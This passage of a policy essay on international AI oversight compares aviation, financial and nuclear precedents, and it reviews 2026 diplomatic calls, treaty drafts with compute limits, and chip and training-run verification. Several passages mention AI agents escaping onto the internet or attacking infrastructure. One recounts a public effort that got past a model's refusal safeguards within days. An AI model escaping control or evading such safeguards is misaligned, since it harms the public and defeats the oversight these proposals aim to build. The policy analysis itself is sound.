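The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot fine a state or ground its aircraft, but it can audit a regulator and publish serious failings, and other states then decide how to respond. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand was not checking its airlines properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and in December the United States also barred them from opening new services. The Thai government reorganised its regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted its public warning in October 2017. American regulators did not restore Thailand's full rating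 until 2025.

Thailand kept its sovereignty throughout. Foreign inspectors did not take over its airlines, and it could have continued to supervise them badly if it had been willing to lose the business. A similar arrangement is probably the most that states with frontier AI developers would accept at first.

Two differences make the aviation model weaker for AI. First, an aircraft has to land somewhere, so the destination state can turn it away, but an AI agent can enter a server without anyone's permission. Second, airlines have a strong commercial reason to be safe because their own passengers die in a crash, while a careless training run may harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

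### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and 11 colleagues adapted this model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. Member states would agree on minimum standards for supervising AI developers. Each state would then write these into its own law, license developers and enforce the rules, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. For example, the organisation's auditors would assess the American regulator, which would itself be responsible for assessing OpenAI.

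The pressure to comply would come from trade. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified state, or to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to it. Certification could require a state to adopt both rules, which would make it harder for a member to free-ride by trading with an outsider.

Certification has a practical advantage over inspecting companies because international officials would not need routine access to model weights or trade secrets. It also puts responsibility on a government that can seize computers and send people to prison.

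One of the paper's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that enforce them badly. No treaty backs it, but banks and investors react to its lists. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years changing its laws and prosecuting offenders to get off that list.

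But Thailand and Pakistan needed access to larger economies, and it's hard to imagine the same pressure working on the United States. American firms use AI in almost everything they make, so a ban on goods produced with AI would cover most American exports and badly hurt the countries enforcing it. The chip restrictions would not work without Washington's cooperation either, because of its hold over the supply chain.

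If the United States joined, it could work with Europe, Japan and Taiwan to make certification a condition for buying chips, which would leave a Gulf state or a Southeast Asian data centre little choice but to comply. The scheme is therefore better suited to stopping developers from moving to a lax country than to making today's home states act. The standards would also have to cover internal testing. Otherwise, a state could earn a certificate by checking finished products while its developers let unreleased agents onto the internet.

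### A "CERN for AI"

Under some proposals, states would build advanced AI together. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and the name now covers very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison in 2025 for a €20 billion scheme to build large data centres, mainly to help Europe catch up. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a laboratory for trustworthy AI costing €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The three-year total is about a twentieth of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. A laboratory with that budget could do valuable safety research, but it probably could not keep up with the leading developers.

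Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a much more radical plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). A single multinational laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. This would end the race between companies, but only if every capable state stopped its own developers from doing this work and trusted the others to do the same.

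Under joint ownership, the people deciding whether to take a risk would bear more of it. In the earlier example of a project worth $100 billion that might cause a $50 trillion disaster, a home state bearing a tenth of the loss would accept up to a 2 percent chance of disaster. If a laboratory's members together bore half the loss and gained the same $100 billion, they would accept at most 0.4 percent, much closer to the 0.2 percent that would suit the whole world.

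People outside the membership, however, could find such a laboratory harder to challenge than a company. A Californian court can hear a case against OpenAI, whereas CERN's immunity kept the Swiss courts from hearing a case against the collider. The danger of copying that immunity became clear in Haiti, where UN peacekeepers introduced cholera in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed almost 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, but in 2016 an American appeal court upheld the dismissal of their case because the UN was immune, regardless of how strong their evidence was.

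Immunity is not always so complete. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued an arm of the World Bank over a coal power station it had financed. The US Supreme Court held that under the general American statute, international organisations have only the immunity of foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity in the United States. The villagers eventually lost because lower courts found that the conduct they complained about had essentially taken place in India. A joint laboratory that sold access to its models in the United States, however, might lose its protection.

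The founders could settle the matter in the laboratory's treaty by waiving immunity for harm to outsiders, or by creating a tribunal that could award compensation and suspend dangerous work. If the EU set up the laboratory as one of its own bodies, an injured Australian could claim damages in the EU's courts, though it would be difficult to prove a serious enough breach of the law. A claimant could also sue a member state in that state's own courts, as the Zurich claimant did in Germany, but the state would again have only one vote among many.

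### What governments asked for in 2026

Almost two thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to an internal UN count reported by Regroup Playbook. The broadest joint statement was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Anthony Albanese signed two days after his office heard about the Medicare breach. More than 30 countries now back the text.

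The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. These proposals cover all of the five functions except joint development, but they ask members only to explore creating the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text is not binding and names no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch.

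The accidents that prompted the call happened during development, so testing before release would not have prevented them. The shared incident reports that the call provides for would have been more useful to Australia.

Its two sponsors are flexible about where the institution would sit. Stubb personally prefers a body like the UN's nuclear agency, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it carries the UN's name. Støre said he would be glad to see the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, take up the subject because they are more focused. Both spoke to Politico, and DCNews relayed its report in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

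Regroup Playbook lists the proposals other governments made at the Assembly. Türkiye suggested a UN convention on AI. Singapore wanted a framework convention, which would set aims and leave the binding details for later. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Britain proposed global principles. Principles would require the least of states, while mandatory testing would require new laws in most countries. Germany and Singapore could pass such laws for their own markets, but not for a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

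France organised a smaller and more detailed agreement on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the companies that joined them. Developers are to allow independent evaluation, disclose known risks and build ways to shut their models down. These evaluations should cover loss of control as well as misuse, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results.

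The companies' signatures may matter more than those of five of the six states, since only France has a leading frontier developer, though Canada has the smaller Cohere. But Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Japan's, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the video meeting, but neither country signed. Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

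China has asked for international coordination for longer than most of these governments. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 President Xi Jinping promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. He has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

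Much of what Xi offers is access to AI, which poorer countries want and American companies charge for. But sharing models openly does little to control them, and it is still unclear whether China would let foreign officials examine its developers.

### Trump's refusal and the talks with China

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, chaired by Xi, Donald Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that "we won't allow that to happen" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. The United States had already refused to sign a much vaguer summit statement in Paris in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, complaining instead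 that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance (Olson, *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*).

The Trump administration makes international agreements about AI when they protect America's lead. Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners, including Australia, Britain, India and Singapore, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The administration seems to object specifically to outside limits on American developers.

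The United States also agreed to a formal dialogue on AI with China around the time of Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, when both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). After a second summit in September, the White House announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other.

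In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The public results so far are a forum, a promised warning line and a plan to compare testing methods. The governments have announced no common standard or joint test, and neither has agreed to let the other check its developers.

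Even a modest communication channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war. Officials would need to know in advance when they must call. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A comparable AI agreement could require notification when, for example, an agent enters the other country's critical infrastructure or a developer loses control of a model outside its own computers. An agreement between two governments would still leave out other countries, where most of the victims might live.

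The leaders of the G20 are due to meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). The American hosts' three priorities are less regulation, affordable energy, and innovation in AI and other new technologies. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026) reports that they did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. South Africa, whose president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, is also excluded, according to Menéndez's *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. An agreement on oversight there would be surprising. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027, and Burnham has said he will put AI at the centre of it, so Støre may get what he wants then.

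### Objections to a strong institution

Many people who take AI risk seriously still do not want a powerful international body, partly because whoever controlled it might control the technology. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) argues against merging Western AI projects because a single project would have fewer rivals to check it and would make it easier for a small group to seize power. A worldwide monopoly would have no outside rivals, and its host state could be tempted to take it over.

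The objection is very strong against a laboratory with a monopoly. It is much weaker against an organisation that only audits national regulators, because that organisation would have no advanced AI of its own to misuse. Power is also already concentrated, as the UN panel's figures on computing show, so the realistic comparison is between an international body and a few companies under two governments.

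Critics also say that diplomacy is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). In *Statement* (2026), for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre similarly calls on every country to immediately license AI companies and shut out those that fail basic safety requirements.

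Aviation gives this objection some support. After a Malaysian airliner disappeared with 239 people on board in March 2014, ICAO took 20 months to adopt a standard for tracking aircraft, which did not apply until November 2018. A frontier model can become obsolete in far less time. An AI organisation could move faster by putting general duties in its treaty and letting a technical committee update the tests, subject to objections from members. National enforcement does not have to wait for such an organisation, but Spielkamp's plan depends on American prosecutors. Australians cannot make them act, just as they cannot make the United States sign a treaty.

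An inspectorate could also come to serve the companies it inspects. Developers have most of the expertise, can pay far more than a UN agency, and would gain from rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the American regulator did so two days later. Other countries could act first because ICAO members keep the power to close their airspace. An international AI body will need its own money and technical staff, and the treaty should let states reject a model that the body has approved.

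Trump and Vance are most concerned about lost benefits. A cautious agency would be blamed for any disaster it allowed but very little for a medicine that arrived five years late, so it would have a reason to refuse approval too often. Poorer countries could suffer most if its rules froze the present distribution of AI, which is why the Finnish and Norwegian call warns against widening the gap in access. Regroup Playbook, by contrast, argues that common rules helped aviation grow to 5 billion passengers a year. Cheaper flights and rising incomes would have increased passenger numbers anyway, but the rules clearly did not prevent that growth.

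The downside of a strong institution depends on how many projects it could block. A body that examined only the largest training runs would leave most useful AI alone, and requiring several members to agree before halting a run would reduce the risk that a single nervous government stopped it by mistake. The body would still need to know which runs were taking place and what they involved. Regroup Playbook doubts that this is possible, because people can copy and modify software far more easily than they can make nuclear material.

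## The nuclear precedent for AI oversight

Most plans for a powerful international AI body take nuclear control as their model, even though nuclear material is much harder to make than a copy of a computer program. Supporters of these plans point out that governments once faced a technology that could destroy them, and that most of them then let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants. They argue that governments could do the same for AI.

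An argument from precedent depends on how well the two cases match in whatever made the first arrangement work. Both technologies may be frightening, but that proves little if nuclear inspectors succeed because uranium is rare, heavy and radioactive. Five points matter most when comparing AI with an earlier problem that states tried to solve by treaty:

- who acts: whether governments or companies do the dangerous work, and how many of them can do it;
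- what outsiders can see: how easily they can detect the activity and measure it;
- what is scarce: whether the activity needs something rare enough to control;
- how harm arises: whether somebody has to decide to cause it, or an accident or ordinary use is enough;
- who gains from restraint: whether the states that could do the harm are better off if everyone holds back.

Even a close precedent does not guarantee that an AI agreement would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites many earlier treaties in support of its draft AI treaty, but acknowledges that a precedent shows only that states can set up a mechanism, not that it will achieve its purpose.

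### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its secretary of state asked a committee how the world might control atomic energy. The committee enlisted a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the two officials in charge, was finished that March.

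The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If each country ran its own reactors and promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with its plutonium, and rivalry would tempt every government to cheat. The consultants wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. A mine opened by anyone else would then be a "red light" whatever its owner said, so nobody would have to prove what a government intended.

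They also thought that an agency with only police powers would soon fall behind. Its staff would not know enough to recognise a new danger, and good scientists would not want to work there.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, then made important changes to the report and presented it in June 1946. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no state able to veto the punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, settle the controls afterwards and keep their vetoes.

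Each side had good reason to refuse the order of steps the other proposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy theirs before they could check what the Soviet Union was building. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other more and more since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

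Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the world's most powerful state, officially proposed handing its nuclear technology to an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that radical plans can win wide support when people see a technology as a threat to their existence, but that some of the support will be shallow or cynical.

### The bargain that lasted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer's group had wanted. It grew out of a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower, who proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The agency helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert it to weapons, but it owns no mines and runs no power reactors.

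Most of those checks rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It lets five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

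President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American protection instead or found a bomb too expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most other issues, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also required the least of the states best able to block it.

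### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 30 and ships 25, it should have 105 left. If inspectors measure only 95, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency compares such losses with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a weapon within weeks. They allow a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to turn into a weapon.

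Measurement error makes this difficult at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. An error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and radiation sensors. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

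An audit also covers only what a state declares. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

Inspectors discovered that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false 14 years before the country tested a bomb, but neither sanctions nor negotiations prevented the test. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated at least three. The agency demanded access to two waste sites that American satellites had photographed, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal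 a day before it was due to take effect, but it expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In Iran, inspectors long knew the size of the declared stockpile. A 2015 agreement limited it to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The attacks damaged the plants, but they also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the agency. The inspectors, who had been the best source of information about what was in the plants, lost track of the uranium.

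### From a call for an agency to a conditional treaty

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers use their systems.

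The IAEA does only a little of this. Its inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors and decide whether they are safe. OpenAI was in effect asking for an international regulator with more power over American companies than the IAEA has over American power stations.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a more detailed plan, which they call a conditional treaty. Training runs above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

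The weak point is how auditors would reach a finding. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They add that tests for dangerous abilities can rule out a danger more reliably than they can confirm one. A model that fails a hard biology exam probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Because auditors would often have to decide on inconclusive evidence, most runs would go ahead if auditors had to prove danger, and most would stop if developers had to prove safety. The existing network of institutes would also need new powers and Chinese membership.

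### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Their draft of 15 articles would stop development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

The draft forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, who would examine the code and data. Smaller runs would be unsupervised. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP. The table below compares these limits with other thresholds and with some models.

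| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Lowest threshold in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed |
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: supervision begins |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty: limit on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: limit on new training runs |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025 |
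| 10^25 | EU AI Act's presumption of large-scale risk |
| 10^26 | California's threshold, which the largest runs exceed by outside estimates |

The limit is therefore at most a hundredth of what the largest runs use. MIRI's *Summary* gives an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the ban would rule out new models on a scale that OpenAI reached by March 2023. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable.

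To enforce the limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and go on running old models. Governments would submit a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not establish. An undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its use, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

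The draft would also ban or require supervision of research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. There is a precedent for restricting ideas in United States law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

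The treaty's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. The two could amend the treaty for all parties without the others' consent. Australia would gain protection from foreign training runs but, as now, would have no vote on the rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give every party a vote in a yearly conference and set up a council of 15, ten of them elected. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it could change the rules faster.

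A short-notice visit to a suspected secret site would need the unanimous approval of the two-member council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. To compensate, the draft would have both countries run their own intelligence efforts and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The other text would let a simple majority approve an inspection.

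Countries outside the treaty could buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from its members only with special permission. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, could not easily join as a state. But it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. If a country outside the treaty seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort air strikes.

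This part of the draft has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first. Members would promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a non-party has made no such promise, and its allies might retaliate.

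Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. They suggest a path that begins with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. The draft is also aimed more at superintelligence than at accidents with existing models. An agent much like the one in the Medicare portal could still go online during a small training run that nobody had to approve.

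### When the limits should end

A government deciding whether to accept such limits will want to know how it could get out of them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending its limits once it had achieved its aim. They mostly provide for a dissatisfied state to leave. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving, and North Korea is the only party to have used the clause.

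Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria: whether they track the real danger, whether they leave states enough freedom to change their minds, whether everyone can verify that they have been met, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety, and developers could spend the wait preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems will be safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could stage an accident.

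Technical tests are more relevant, but they can make a model seem safer than it is. Finke describes a company's attempt to stop people from getting harmful answers out of its model. In about 3,000 hours of paid testing, nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

Finke therefore recommends that the limits last five years while a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke worries that a non-party might start to catch up, leaving members too little time to respond.

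Finke's plan would be easier to sign than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has no end date and requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. But under Finke's plan the limits lapse unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wanted to race would only have to wait five years and collect chips in the meantime. A better default would be to keep the limits in place until a large majority of parties, including both leading states, agreed to relax them. Fewer governments would accept that, and it would give each leading state a veto over ending the limits.

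### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state sought AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

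The proposal doesn't require states to sign a treaty or trust each other, and it fits how they already behave. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

Deterrence of this kind is also harder to keep stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI version, a state would have to strike before any harm occurred, based on its own estimate of what a rival's unfinished model might do. If it waited too long, the rival could have copied the weights elsewhere, but if it acted too soon, it would have bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country over a model that posed no serious danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreed steps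 of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what each side is building. These measures would help, but rivals working them out would be negotiating most of what a treaty contains. Countries such as Australia, which could not sabotage an American developer and would not want to, would still depend on the restraint of others.

### Who acts, and what outsiders can see

In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so President Truman could offer to hand them over. Private companies now own nearly all frontier AI, an important difference that may matter less than it seems. States have long enforced arms treaties against private industry. For example, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law that made its chemical companies comply. The US nuclear regulator also stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear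 power plant. The large frontier AI developers are few enough to supervise closely.

The harder problem is political, because much of the American stock market now depends on AI, whereas few people's savings depended on uranium in 1946. A president who signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would have to explain investors' losses to voters and might have to compensate AI companies.

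Inspectors can find large data centres by their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 100 days needs about 12,000 H100s, so a secret project on today's frontier scale would probably be detectable. A run that just reached the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would need about 120 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building.

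What the chips are doing is much harder to see than where they are. Plutonium gives off radiation, and dust from a nuclear plant can show years later what its operators did there, as the North Korean samples did. A computation leaves only records, which the operator can delete or fake. Scher and colleagues list several ways round this:

- Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.
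- They could compare the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared work should need.
- They could rerun a random sample of the declared work and check that the results match. If 2 percent of a developer's records were false and inspectors reran 200 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent.
- Chips could contain tamper-resistant parts that report or restrict their use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop.

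These methods are more promising than the usual claim that nobody can inspect software would suggest, but no two rival states are known to have tried any of them on each other's frontier data centres. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a skilled cheat might hide violations within them. Limits on connections may fail against reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets scored, because the attempts look much like ordinary use. Rerunning records cannot reveal an undeclared cluster. The United States and China could test these methods on a few commercial data centres now, before agreeing to any limits, and would learn a great deal about whether a treaty is worth negotiating.

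### Scarce chips and plentiful ideas

Software is easy to copy, and Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could recall weights that developers have already published. They propose controlling the making of new models, which still takes thousands of scarce chips from a handful of suppliers. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect, and recent American export controls show that a government can restrict the chips, though smugglers get some through.

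But the answer holds only until someone builds a model that is dangerous merely to run. Governments would then have to control how people used every copy. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 had not reached that point. Models have improved a great deal since, so their argument gets weaker each year without an agreement.

Better algorithms weaken the nuclear comparison further. According to one cited estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds a year on average. If that continued, a developer could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years. The secret project would need about 1,300 chips instead of 12,000 after two years, and about 150 after four, few enough that intelligence services might miss them. Uranium enrichment technology has also improved, but a bomb still needs kilograms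 of material.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The biggest question about the approach is whether restricting research could work. It would at least slow research down, since most researchers obey the law and want careers and publications. But new ideas, unlike chips, don't require factories, and a few people with ordinary computers might find one without any inspector hearing about it. The 1946 argument about police agencies also applies here, because a treaty body that employed inspectors but did no frontier research would gradually lose the ability to recognise the discoveries it was meant to prevent. The draft lets the body test models trained within the limits, which would help only partly.

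A treaty might last longer if it aimed for a delay of several years instead of a permanent halt. Its limits would still bind the largest developers, who are the easiest to detect, while researchers worked on safety and governments worked on verification.

### Harm without a decision

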